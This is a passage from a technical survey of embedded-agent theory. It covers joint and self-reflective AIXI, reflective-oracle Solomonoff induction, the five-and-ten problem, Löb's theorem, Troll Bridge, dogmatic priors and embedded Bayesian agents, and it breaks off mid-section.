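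The missing probability could affect the agent's choices. When an agent sums rewards over possible percepts, the probability that the history ends adds nothing to the sum. Suppose that at some step in this environment, with $\gamma = 0.9$, joint AIXI gives probability 0.6 to the history ending if it plays 1, but expects no end after playing 0. Playing 1 then looks worth at most 0.4, while playing 0 once and 1 ever after looks worth up to 0.9. The agent would play 0 and miss a reward it could have had.

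Normalising $\xi_U$ gives a positive result, Theorem 11, which applies the result of Lattimore and colleagues about computable rules (restated as Theorem 10) to environments. If the true environment is deterministic, can be approximated from below by a program, and never stops returning percepts on the actual sequence of actions, then the normalised predictor's probability for the next percept tends to 1, whatever that sequence is.

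The proof cites the version of the theorem that requires the rule to halt on every input. An environment that would stop responding after a sequence of actions other than the actual one doesn't meet that condition. Lattimore and colleagues also prove a version that covers such environments, because it requires the rule to halt only along the actual sequence.

Like the merging of opinions, Theorem 11 guarantees nothing about actions the agent doesn't take. It also doesn't cover environments with any element of chance, although AIXI's guarantees do. Wyeth and Hutter think the theorem is unlikely to extend to those environments, but they leave the question open.

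### Joint AIXI as the source of the awkward sequence

The negative theorems require actions that no program can generate. If both actions and percepts followed computable rules, the whole history would be a computable sequence, and ordinary Solomonoff induction would learn it. An adversary picks the actions in the proof, whereas a real agent picks its own. Joint AIXI's choices may still be incomputable, because it makes them by comparing values that no program can calculate exactly.

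Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) explain in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that a Solomonoff predictor can't be one of its own hypotheses, because it needs a halting oracle and they lack one. The same obstacle arises for policy classes, since an agent that chooses actions with such a predictor generally lies outside the class too. Joint AIXI therefore has no guarantee that it will learn to predict its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter treat those actions as adversarial for lack of a better assumption.

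This worst case may never arise. If joint AIXI eventually settles on playing 1 forever in $\mu_{\text{id}}$, the history from then on is all ones, which is computable, so the predictions converge to the truth. The same happens if the agent settles into any computable routine in a deterministic, computable environment. The failure can last only if joint AIXI keeps producing an incomputable sequence of actions and those actions keep the predictor predicting the end. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether this can happen.

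They conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI supports Hutter's original decision to give AIXI a special mixture over environments.

### Wyeth's repair

Two months later, Wyeth proposed replacing the universal distribution with one built from a reflective oracle. He calls the result self-reflective AIXI, and its decision rule AEDT w.r.t. rOSI, meaning action-evidential decision theory with respect to reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction. The predictor is a dominant mixture $\xi_O$ over all universes that a program can compute with the oracle, of the kind that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* constructs. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, given the history and that action:

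$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) \in \arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi_O}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}a\Big)$$

Joint AIXI's definition has only one maximum, as Self-AIXI's does. Wyeth finds this more natural for an agent that is uncertain about its own future behaviour. Having one maximum also means that the agent doesn't assume it will control all its later actions, an assumption that can be false if its hardware is damaged.

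In the project example, this agent counts starting as evidence about itself and about the other machine. It values starting at

$$0.8\times0.9\times0.9 + 0.2\times0.2\times0.2 \approx 0.66.$$

The four agents compare as follows when each has the beliefs described above and the other machine's result arrives at the end.

| Agent | Later actions | The present action is evidence about | Value of starting | Choice |
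|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Planned | Nothing | 0.55 | Starts |
| Self-AIXI | Predicted | Itself | 0.42 | Takes 0.5 |
| Joint AIXI | Planned | The universe | 0.86 | Starts |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Predicted | The universe | 0.66 | Starts |

Self-AIXI multiplies two separate forecasts, 0.76 for its own part and 0.55 for the other machine's. Self-reflective AIXI is equally uncertain about itself, but it believes the two machines tend to succeed or fail together, and the project yields a reward only if both succeed. Its forecast is still too low, as in the door example, because it would always finish once it had started.

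### What the oracle fixes

Wyeth says that an oracle program can compute this agent's policy, by essentially the construction that works for AIXI with a reflective oracle. The agent's hypotheses can then describe its own actions, which would otherwise be incomputable. If the environment is in the class too, so is the universe that the agent and environment form together. The agent then has a grain of truth, and its predictions of both actions and percepts merge with what happens.

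The oracle also removes the failure in Theorem 8, even for actions from outside the class. For any environment $\mu$ in the class, an oracle program can build a universe that takes its percepts from $\mu$ and its action probabilities from $\xi_O$ itself. The mixture dominates this universe, so for some constant $c > 0$,

$$\xi_O(h_{1:t}) \;\geq\; c\,\prod_{k=1}^{t}\xi_O(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

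Dividing both sides by the action probabilities leaves

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\xi_O(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k) \;\geq\; c\,\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

for every sequence of actions. The percept predictions therefore dominate every environment in the class, including random ones. The argument fails for the ordinary universal distribution because its conditional probabilities are ratios of two quantities that a program can only approximate from below. Such a ratio may rise and fall as the approximations improve, so the combined universe need not belong to the class.

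In August 2025, Chiang and Wyeth described this advantage more generally in *Sleeping Experts in the Reflective Solomonoff Prior*. A sleeping expert is a predictor that makes forecasts only at certain times, just as a model of the environment makes forecasts only when a percept is due. They measure a predictor's loss as its total surprise in bits, where an event of probability 1/8 adds three bits. On any sequence, the reflective mixture's loss exceeds that of a team of experts that take turns by at most the length of the programs for the experts and for the schedule, plus a constant. If the experts' programs take 150 bits and the schedule's takes 20, the excess is at most about 170 bits, however long the sequence is.

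In Chiang and Wyeth's result for the ordinary universal distribution, each expert has to predict its own segment independently of the earlier ones. With a reflective oracle, an expert can use the entire history. They have not proved that ordinary Solomonoff induction lacks this stronger property, but they take the result about selected bits as a sign that it lacks it when the experts alternate forever.

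### How much a joint distribution adds

With a reflective oracle, the choice between one distribution and two matters less than the project example suggests. Suppose the mixture environment $\xi$ and the mixture policy $\zeta$ both range over everything that the oracle programs compute. Wyeth shows that there are then positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that, for every history,

$$c_1\,\xi^\zeta(h) \;\leq\; \xi_O(h) \;\leq\; c_2\,\xi^\zeta(h).$$

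The left inequality holds because an oracle program can combine $\xi$ and $\zeta$ into a universe. The right one holds because an oracle program can split $\xi_O$ into an environment, which $\xi$ dominates, and a policy, which $\zeta$ dominates. Wyeth interprets this as a difference in inductive bias. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

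For example, suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times and sees the contents of the closed box after each choice. Self-AIXI does not initially believe that its choice and the contents are linked. But "the box is usually full when I take it alone" is an ordinary hypothesis about how percepts follow actions, and Self-AIXI will believe it after making each choice enough times. Self-reflective AIXI might have expected the link from the first round.

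A constant factor can still allow important differences in behaviour. If the ratio between two distributions can vary by a factor of 1,000, then after an action that the agent never takes, one may give a percept probability 0.9 and the other 0.001. The equivalence therefore does not solve Self-AIXI's off-policy problem.

### What Wyeth concedes

Wyeth calls his post a preliminary investigation and says it contains little new mathematics. Its one theorem about good behaviour, the self-trust result, is broken. He suggests that a special "cooperative" reflective oracle might fix it. Such an oracle might also help the agent in games against copies of itself, where evidence from its own actions should be most useful, but he has not studied either case.

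An agent that initially trusts itself, meaning that it puts most of its belief on the hypothesis that it follows $\pi_S$ in the true environment, may later lose that trust. If the environment is deterministic, only the agent's own actions can count against this hypothesis. When two actions are equally good, $\pi_S$ chooses between them at random, and a rival hypothesis that predicted the chosen action with certainty gains a factor of two relative to self-trust. After ten such predictions in a row, odds of 999 to 1 in favour of self-trust fall below even. For self-trust to last, Wyeth therefore assumes that there is a single best action at every step.

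He also calls it clumsy to build in self-trust through prior weights. The mixture can represent almost any structure, so whatever the designer puts into the prior has only a weak influence, which evidence may override. He isn't sure whether this lack of dogmatism is good, and he would prefer to give the agent such knowledge as logical statements.

The theory also leaves out limits on computation. Wyeth no longer expects AIXI-like models to explain how an agent should use limited computing power, and asks only how an agent with unlimited computing power should act as part of its world. He acknowledges that this risks being a "theory of nothing", because any agent inside a computationally bounded universe must itself be bounded. Letting the agent's computing power grow toward infinity may not solve this problem, since the result could depend on how quickly the agent's power grows relative to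 its environment's.

The theorems about joint AIXI come from a paper and the repair from a post. Wyeth writes that he aims to stand by the central claims of his academic papers ten years later, but discussion often changes his mind about his posts. Meulemans and colleagues provide some independent support, since they study essentially the same agent and arrived at a joint distribution with a grain of truth without knowing of Wyeth's work.

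### Learning before making commitments

Self-reflective AIXI updates on everything it observes, and it can't bind its future choices. Advocates of updateless decision theory see both as weaknesses. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, which Wyeth published ten days after the repair, defends the updating agent but calls its theory "unfinished".

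His example is a bargain with a perfect predictor that tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor offers the agent \$10. On heads, it pays the agent \$1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the \$10 on tails. Before the toss, refusing has an expected value of \$500 and accepting has an expected value of \$5. An updateless agent therefore refuses the \$10 even when it knows the coin landed tails. Self-reflective AIXI includes the result in its history and takes the \$10.

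Wyeth argues that a designer should want the updating agent. The designer already knows a lot about the actual universe, and an updateless agent that starts from a very broad prior would give up rewards in this universe for the sake of universes that don't exist. More experience would never change this. The argument rests partly on his judgement that real life contains almost no such bargains, and he admits that an updating agent that foresaw them would want to rewrite itself to stop updating. He would accept this flaw in an agent that couldn't rewrite itself while it was still learning. He thinks an agent's doubt about whether it controls its future actions is a central part of being embedded in a world, and that a theory shouldn't assume it away.

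Wyeth raises a further difficulty for the updating agent. If the agent read its own source code, it would presumably become almost certain of its next decision. The reflective mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent can condition on a rejected action without dividing by zero. But learning can push that probability very close to zero, and Wyeth leaves open what the agent would then believe about the action's consequences.

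## The five-and-ten problem: false beliefs about actions not taken

Even an agent that is nearly certain of its next action has to compare that action with the alternatives. It therefore needs beliefs about what would follow from actions it doesn't expect to take, and experience may never test those beliefs. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate the danger with an agent that can take either \$5 or \$10 and cares only about money. It should take the \$10. But an agent that treats itself as part of the world may know what it is going to do. Some standard methods of reasoning then lead it to take the \$5, because it believes taking the \$10 would get it nothing.

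Demski and Garrabrant call such a belief a spurious counterfactual. The belief makes the agent avoid the action, so the agent may never get the feedback that would correct the belief. The problem interests them because it is hard to define what would happen if the agent acted differently, even when the agent knows everything about the world. They aren't worried that intelligent machines will fail to pick the larger banknote.

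### A proof that makes itself true

In the strictest version, the agent acts on mathematical proofs. The agent and its universe are two short programs that can refer to each other's source code. The universe pays the agent whatever amount it takes. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of this form, where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10:

*If the agent takes 5, it receives $x$, and if the agent takes 10, it receives $y$.*

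If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes 5, the sentence "if the agent takes 10, it receives 0" is true, whatever reward taking 10 would have brought. This undermines the expectation that the agent would find no proof of that sentence and take 10.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, turns this quirk into a trap. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a sentence $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove $P$ itself. With $\Box$ standing for "it is provable that", this is

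$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

Let $P$ be the sentence with $x = 5$ and $y = 0$. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that $P$ is provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes 5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The agent doesn't take 10, so the second half is true as well.
3. If $P$ is provable, then, $P$ is true. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves this conditional statement.
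4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. The agent can also prove directly from the universe's code that taking 10 yields 10. The two results don't contradict each other, since together they imply only that the agent won't take 10. But the agent's rule is to take 5 as soon as it finds any proof with $x > y$.

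Demski and Garrabrant admit that this rule makes the mistake more likely, because 10 is only the default. A fairer agent would search for both kinds of proof, shortest first, and act on the first one it found. In this simple universe, that agent would take 10, because the correct proof is very short. But if the universe's program were harder to analyse, the correct proof would be longer while the spurious one would stay about the same length, so the agent could find the spurious proof first.

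A common remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes that action. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent then can't prove in advance what it will do, which blocks the spurious proof.

### When the self-model rules an action out

AIXI-style self-predicting agents use probabilities instead of proofs, but an agent that conditions on its actions has a related problem, because it can't assign a value to an action it is certain not to take. A standard Bayesian agent that knows its own source code and chooses deterministically always has this problem, because Bayesian theory assumes that the agent assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows.

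*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that a value can be misleading even when it is well defined, so undefined values aren't the main problem. In its example, taking the optimal action is a sign that cosmic rays have damaged the agent. Conditional on taking that action, the agent would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

A small amount of doubt doesn't solve this. Suppose that an undamaged agent always takes the \$5, that there is a one-in-a-million chance of damage, and that a damaged agent takes the \$10 and then needs a repair costing \$20. Conditional on taking the \$10, damage is certain, so the agent values that action at −\$10. The value would be the same if the chance of damage were one in a trillion. The agent would still refuse the \$10, and taking the \$10 indicates damage only because an undamaged agent never does it.

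The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that enough self-knowledge usually keeps an agent from treating its choices as bad news in this way. For instance, an agent that has already checked its circuits learns nothing about damage from its choice. But in this example, the check also rules out the only circumstance in which the agent takes the \$10, so the probability of taking it falls to zero and the value of taking it becomes undefined again.

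### A grain of uncertainty is not enough

Meulemans and colleagues avoid undefined values by requiring a grain of uncertainty, which means the agent's beliefs give every finite history a positive probability. Including one universe in which all actions and percepts are random meets this requirement, but the resulting values may still be unreasonable.

The following example, constructed for illustration, shows how the answer can go wrong. The agent considers three universes:

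| Universe | Weight | The agent takes | The agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.989 | \$5 | \$5 |
| Unlucky | 0.010 | \$10 | \$0 |
| Lucky | 0.001 | \$10 | \$10 |

In reality, taking the \$10 would pay \$10. Conditioning on taking it rules out the usual universe and leaves the other two with their relative weights unchanged, so the expected payment $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid 10] = \frac{0.010\times0 + 0.001\times10}{0.010+0.001} \approx 0.91$$

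The agent compares \$0.91 with \$5 and takes the \$5. Shifting a billionth of the weight to a completely random universe would satisfy the grain of uncertainty condition and hardly change the result.

The agent also has a grain of truth here. It takes the \$5 and receives \$5, exactly as in the usual universe, which has 98.9% of the weight, so its beliefs about what happens are nearly perfect. But the agent never takes the \$10 in the usual universe, so the value it assigns to taking the \$10 depends entirely on the remaining 1.1%.

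Correcting the usual universe doesn't help either. Suppose that the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the \$10 there and would receive \$10 for it. Conditioning on such an unlikely action reduces that universe's weight to almost nothing, so the value of taking the \$10 rises by less than a tenth of a cent.

Experience doesn't correct the error either. Suppose the agent faces the same choice every day, it takes the \$10 on only 1% of days in the lucky and unlucky universes, and the \$5 always pays \$5. As the agent keeps taking the \$5, the usual universe gains weight, and after 1,000 days the agent's probability of taking the \$10 has fallen from about 1 in 9,000 to about 5 in a billion. But the lucky and unlucky universes assign the same probability to each day's events, so the odds between them are still 10 to 1, and the agent still values the \$10 at \$0.91.

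### AIXI can make the same mistake

AIXI has no self-model, but it can also have false beliefs about actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy $\pi$, they constructed a dogmatic prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ because it expects any deviation to end all reward.

Their construction starts with an ordinary mixture environment $\xi$ and adds an environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces the same percepts as $\xi$, with the same probabilities. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

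$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It still gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class.

While the agent follows $\pi$, no percept can distinguish $\nu$ from $\xi$, so its credence in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating brings reward only if $\nu$ is false, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent is about 95% sure that deviating would be disastrous and values it at 0.048 at most. It therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

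The policy can be almost anything, including doing nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language that determines which environments count as simple. In sequence prediction, changing the language changes the number of errors by only a bounded amount. No such bound is known for an agent that acts, because a bad prior can keep the agent from collecting the evidence against it. Leike and Hutter prove that dogmatic priors exist, but not that an ordinary programming language would produce one.

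### What self-prediction adds

Joint beliefs make this mistake easier to make. AIXI avoids an action only if the action causes low reward under some hypothesis, but an agent with joint beliefs may avoid it merely because the action and low reward occur in the same universe.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that all rewards are about to stop, whatever it does. For AIXI, this lowers the value of every action equally and doesn't affect its choice. Now suppose an agent with joint beliefs is certain it would take action $b$ in the universe where rewards stop, but thinks it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking $b$ in the universe where they continue. Conditioning on $b$ raises the probability that rewards will stop from 1% to about 91%. So the agent avoids $b$, although $b$ has no effect on the rewards in either universe.

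Meulemans and colleagues note that their agents can take any deviation from a policy as strong evidence of living in a low-reward universe, which could make the problem of dogmatic beliefs worse. They also prove that for any deterministic policy and any environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response, a counterpart of the result about AIXI.

An agent that predicts its later actions instead of planning them may also see less reason to experiment. Suppose that AIXI faces the daily choice between \$5 and \$10 and considers it ten times as likely that the \$10 always pays nothing as that it always pays \$10. It can try the \$10 once, continue if it pays, and otherwise return to the \$5. In the normalised units used for values, this plan is worth

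$$\tfrac{1}{11}\times10 + \tfrac{10}{11}\times5\gamma$$

dollars a day. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about \$5.41, so AIXI tries the \$10 and discovers its mistake. It does so whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.9.

An agent with the three-universe beliefs that optimises only its present action doesn't try the \$10. It expects to take the \$10 on only 1% of later days in both the lucky and the unlucky universe, so it expects to make almost no use of what it would learn. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it values trying the \$10 at about \$4.92 a day, and a higher $\gamma$ doesn't change its choice. An agent with the same joint beliefs that planned its later actions would behave like AIXI here, so the loss comes from how the first agent predicts its own later actions. It would avoid the loss if it had learned to expect sensible later choices.

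Self-AIXI avoids the first weakness because its actions are never evidence about its environment, but it has the second. Its false beliefs are typically about its own later actions, as in the erring-policy example.

### Forced exploration

The most direct fix is to make the agent try each action occasionally. If the agent in the daily example takes the \$10 once and receives \$10, the weight of the unlucky universe drops to zero and the agent's estimate rises to almost \$10. Kim and Lee's theorem for exploring Self-AIXI relies on the same effect.

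Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it can treat the exploratory rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices. They suggest that the agent could take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

Random actions can also mislead the agent, because an act may have different consequences when it is rare and unpredictable than when it is a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A random theft might go unpunished, since the interviewer couldn't have predicted it and may not hold a single anomaly against the agent. The agent would then have evidence from exploration that stealing benefits it. But if it adopted stealing as a policy,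 the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire the agent.

*Troll Bridge*, a post that explains results by Sam Eisenstat, presents a harder case. An agent can cross a bridge to gain 10 or stay and gain 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. In the proof-based version, the bad reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever action it can prove to have the better result.

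Suppose the agent could prove that crossing gives −10, and crossed anyway. It would cross only if it had also proved that crossing gives a better result, so its logic would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing gives −10 would therefore make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove the claim, so it doesn't cross.

This agent's refusal to cross is reasonable, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, but its certainty that the bridge would explode is strange. In a version with probabilities, the agent follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. The same argument convinces the agent that crossing would end in an explosion, so it makes the clear mistake of refusing to cross even if the explosion would mean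 a loss of only 0.000001 and its logic is almost certainly sound.

Random exploration resembles the chicken rule because both make the agent take an action for reasons other than the action's merits. If the troll also punishes exploratory crossings, a similar proof works. The post adds, without giving the proof, that an agent based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, might cross safely for a long time and then stop once it discovered the argument.

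A commenter on the post replied that the agent's reasoning seems sane, because crossing really would show that its logic was inconsistent. The post's author compared this to chess. A player who assumed that an unusual move would prove them insane, and that they would therefore play badly afterwards, might reject a good move only because they hadn't planned to make it. The player should work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it is insane. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't supply a better rule, and the author accepts that the problem may be too hard.

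Self-AIXI and the other agents in its family don't look for proofs about their own source code, so the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. *Troll Bridge* makes the same exception for ordinary reinforcement learners, which can keep crossing if their initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough. A troll that punished only random crossings could still mislead a learner that started with a low estimate, because the learner would cross only at random and would be punished each time. Kim and Lee's theorem doesn't cover such a troll, because environments in their framework respond only to the history and the action, not to the agent's reason for acting.

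### Intervening on the action, or taking it as an input

Intervening on the action solves the cosmic-ray example. The chance of damage remains one in a million whichever note the agent considers, so the expected repair bill is negligible and the agent takes the \$10.

In the three-universe example, intervention leaves the weights at 0.989, 0.010 and 0.001, and the agent needs to know how much it would receive in each universe for taking the \$10. The usual universe is only a distribution over histories in which the agent takes the \$5, so the designer has to specify the amount there. Taking the \$10 is worth \$9.90 if the designer specifies \$10, and \$0.01 if the designer specifies \$0. Both versions of the usual universe fit everything the agent will observe as long as it takes the \$5.

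AIXI and Self-AIXI require the missing information from the start, because their environments take the action as an input and must give probabilities for the percepts that follow every action. This can help an agent generalise. For example, "The agent receives the amount printed on the note it takes" is a simple rule that covers both notes. Each day the agent takes the \$5 and receives \$5, this rule gains support over rules that predict other payments, and the agent's confidence in it carries over to the \$10. But the evidence can't favour it over a rule under which the \$5 note pays \$5 and the \$10 note pays nothing. The agent has to choose between these two rules using its prior, and if the prior is dogmatic, it will choose the wrong one.

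Demski and Garrabrant have a more basic objection to this solution. When people analyse a decision problem, they imagine putting different agents into it and comparing the results. To do this, they must already have divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with a gap where the agent goes, and making that division is most of the task. An agent inside the universe can't observe the division. It sees a single history, in which it takes one action at a time. A video-game player avoids this difficulty only because the game comes with a controller, which separates the player from the game.

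Demski and Garrabrant also note that people have no trouble taking the \$10. Someone who knows they will take it may have an absurd idea of what would make them take the \$5 instead, such as having gone blind. This idea does no harm, because it only discourages the worse choice. The formal agents can have equally absurd ideas about the better choice, and Demski and Garrabrant don't know what prevents this in people.

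### When a model mistakes its own guess for knowledge

Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on conditioning, not intervention, partly because large sequence models, such as language models, estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. But a sequence model that conditions on its own output can also acquire false beliefs about the actions it does take. Pedro Ortega and colleagues examined these beliefs in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021) and called them auto-suggestive delusions.

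The error can arise when a model learns from experts who knew something the records leave out. Suppose a model learns from doctors' notes. The doctors had seen a test showing whether each patient's infection was bacterial or viral, but the notes contain only the drug given each day and the patient's response. The doctors gave the right drug 90% of the time. A patient improves on a given day with probability 3/4 on the right drug and 1/4 on the wrong one.

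Now the model treats a new patient without seeing a test result, and the two kinds of infection are equally likely. It imitates the doctors by choosing at random between an antibiotic and an antiviral drug, and it chooses the antibiotic. In the notes, an antibiotic was good evidence of a bacterial infection, so conditioning on this choice moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of bacteria. If the patient doesn't improve, the odds fall only to 3:1. The model is then likely to give the antibiotic again and treat that choice as further evidence of bacteria.

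The table follows a patient who receives the antibiotic three days in a row without improving.

| Days on the antibiotic without improvement | Odds of bacterial infection, conditioning on the drug | Odds of bacterial infection, intervening on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| 1 | 3:1 | 1:3 |
| 2 | 9:1 | 1:9 |
| 3 | 27:1 | 1:27 |

After three days, the model that conditions assigns a probability of about 96% to a bacterial infection, while the model that intervenes assigns the same probability to a viral one. If the infection is viral, the model that conditions may never correct its error, because once its probability for bacteria is high, its own choices add evidence for bacteria faster on average than the patient's responses remove it.

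Ortega and colleagues recommend that a model treat its own actions as interventions and its percepts as evidence. They also show that training can teach the difference. If the model learns from the actions the expert took, it learns to treat actions as evidence. To teach it to treat its actions as interventions, the trainer lets the model act and corrects it with what the expert would have done in its place.

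The doctors' choices were evidence of the infection because the doctors had seen the test. The model's choices would also be evidence if it had access to the result, so its mistake is a false belief about where its actions come from. An agent with joint beliefs could avoid this mistake if its beliefs included universes in which an uninformed agent chooses the drugs, because the choices there carry no information about the infection. Notes written only by informed doctors contain no examples of such a universe.

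## Embedded Bayesian agents: beliefs about universes that include the agent

An agent that conditions on its own action can draw false conclusions about the world, but it can also learn something true about other agents that work the way it does. Meulemans and colleagues build a theory of multi-agent learning on this possibility. Their embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings, including any other agents. When there are several agents, each has to predict others that are also predicting it. Under some learning methods, an agent anticipates how others will learn, but often on the assumption that they don't do the same, which is false if everyone uses the method.

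### One mixture and two updates

The agent starts with a countable class of universes $\lambda$ and gives each a prior weight $w(\lambda)$. The mixture universe is the weighted average of these universes, $\rho(h) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h)$. Joint AIXI uses this construction with a particular class.

The agent updates the weights twice in each time step. It first updates them on its action:

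$$w(\lambda \mid h_{<t}a_t) = w(\lambda \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

When the percept arrives, it updates them again:

$$w(\lambda \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\lambda \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\lambda(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

Suppose a universe gives the agent's action probability 0.8 and the percept probability 0.3, while the mixture gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The universe's weight doubles when the agent acts and returns to its old value when the percept arrives.

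The probability $\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ is the agent's self-model, and $\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ is its environment model. Both depend on the same weights, so an action can change the agent's predictions about its environment, and a percept can change its predictions about its own actions.

### Planning with and without the self-model

To choose actions, the agent needs a rule for what would follow from each one. Meulemans and colleagues take this rule from the environment model and replace the self-model with a policy $\pi$ of the agent's choice:

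$$\rho^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\rho(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

The embedded best response is the policy with the highest value under $\rho^\pi$ after every history. An agent that follows it plans as AIXI does, maximizing over its actions at every later step and ignoring its own forecasts of what it will do. It needs a grain of uncertainty, because otherwise some conditional probabilities would be undefined.

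The one-step planner uses the self-model instead. It takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q_\rho(h,a) = \sum_e \rho(e \mid ha)\big((1-\gamma)r + \gamma V_\rho(hae)\big),$$

where $V_\rho$ is the expected reward if the mixture universe generates all later actions and percepts. Despite its name, the one-step planner takes the whole future into account. It optimises only the present action, by the same rule as Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI.

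A $k$-step planner optimises the present action and the next $k-1$, and relies on the self-model after that. Its values follow from those of a planner with one step fewer, starting from $Q^1_\rho = Q_\rho$:

$$Q^k_\rho(h,a) = \sum_e \rho(e \mid ha)\Big((1-\gamma)r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}_\rho(hae,a')\Big)$$

An informal argument suggests that such a planner ends up planning ahead without limit. It starts by planning $k$ steps ahead. Once its self-model has learned to predict $k$-step planning, planning $k$ steps on top of those predictions has the effect of planning $2k$ steps ahead, and so on. To prove this, Meulemans and colleagues need the sensible off-policy condition that Catt and colleagues assumed for Self-AIXI.

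They then prove that this condition can fail. For any fixed $k$, there is a computable environment and a programming language for measuring simplicity such that the planner never converges to the embedded best response, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth. The proof uses dogmatic beliefs like those Leike and Hutter constructed for AIXI. The result also covers Self-AIXI, so it disproves the conjecture that the condition holds in all but exotic classes. But it shows only that some programming language causes the failure, and a more natural one might not.

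Planning more steps ahead limits the damage. Replacing the self-model's forecasts with optimal behaviour after $k$ steps can raise a value by at most $\gamma^k$, so by the agent's own estimate, a $k$-step planner falls short of the embedded best response by at most $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is below 0.01 for 44 steps, but it is 0.9 for one step, which is almost no protection. If the number of steps grows without limit as the agent gains experience, the planner approaches the best response, and this result does not require the off-policy condition.

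### When the predictions become accurate

The main guarantee for these agents, Theorem 3.11, applies the merging of opinions to whole universes. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $\pi$ the policy the agent really follows, so that $\mu^\pi$ is the true universe. If $\rho$ dominates $\mu^\pi$, then with $\mu^\pi$-probability 1

$$D_\infty(\rho,\mu^\pi \mid h_{1:t}) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad D_\infty(\rho,\mu^\pi \mid h_{1:t}a_{t+1}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

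The theorem applies to the embedded best response and to every $k$-step planner, provided $\rho$ also has a grain of uncertainty. Even an agent that ignores its self-model when planning therefore learns to predict its own actions. If several agents in the same world all meet the conditions, each learns to predict the others, including the effects of their predictions about it. The guarantee covers only the actions the agents actually take.

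Meulemans and colleagues describe the resulting agent as acting as if its actions decide which universe it lives in. In the simplest case, every universe is deterministic, so each has a fixed course and value, and taking an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else. The one-step planner picks the action for which the remaining universes have the highest average value. Percepts then rule out more universes, which keeps the agent from believing whatever it likes. By the theorem, the agent's beliefs about what will happen eventually match the universe it was in all along, although that universe need not be the best one it could have had.

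### Functional similarity

A universe that gives every history positive probability splits into exactly one policy and one environment. The prior over universes is then a joint prior $w(\pi,\nu)$ over policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues call the agent's beliefs decoupled if $w(\pi,\nu) = w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$ for every policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$, and coupled otherwise.

Self-AIXI's beliefs are decoupled. An embedded agent with decoupled beliefs acts like an AIXI-type agent if it follows the embedded best response, and like Self-AIXI if it is a one-step planner. Any difference in behaviour must therefore come from coupling in the embedded agent's beliefs.

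The degree of functional similarity measures how strongly the prior couples a policy to an environment:

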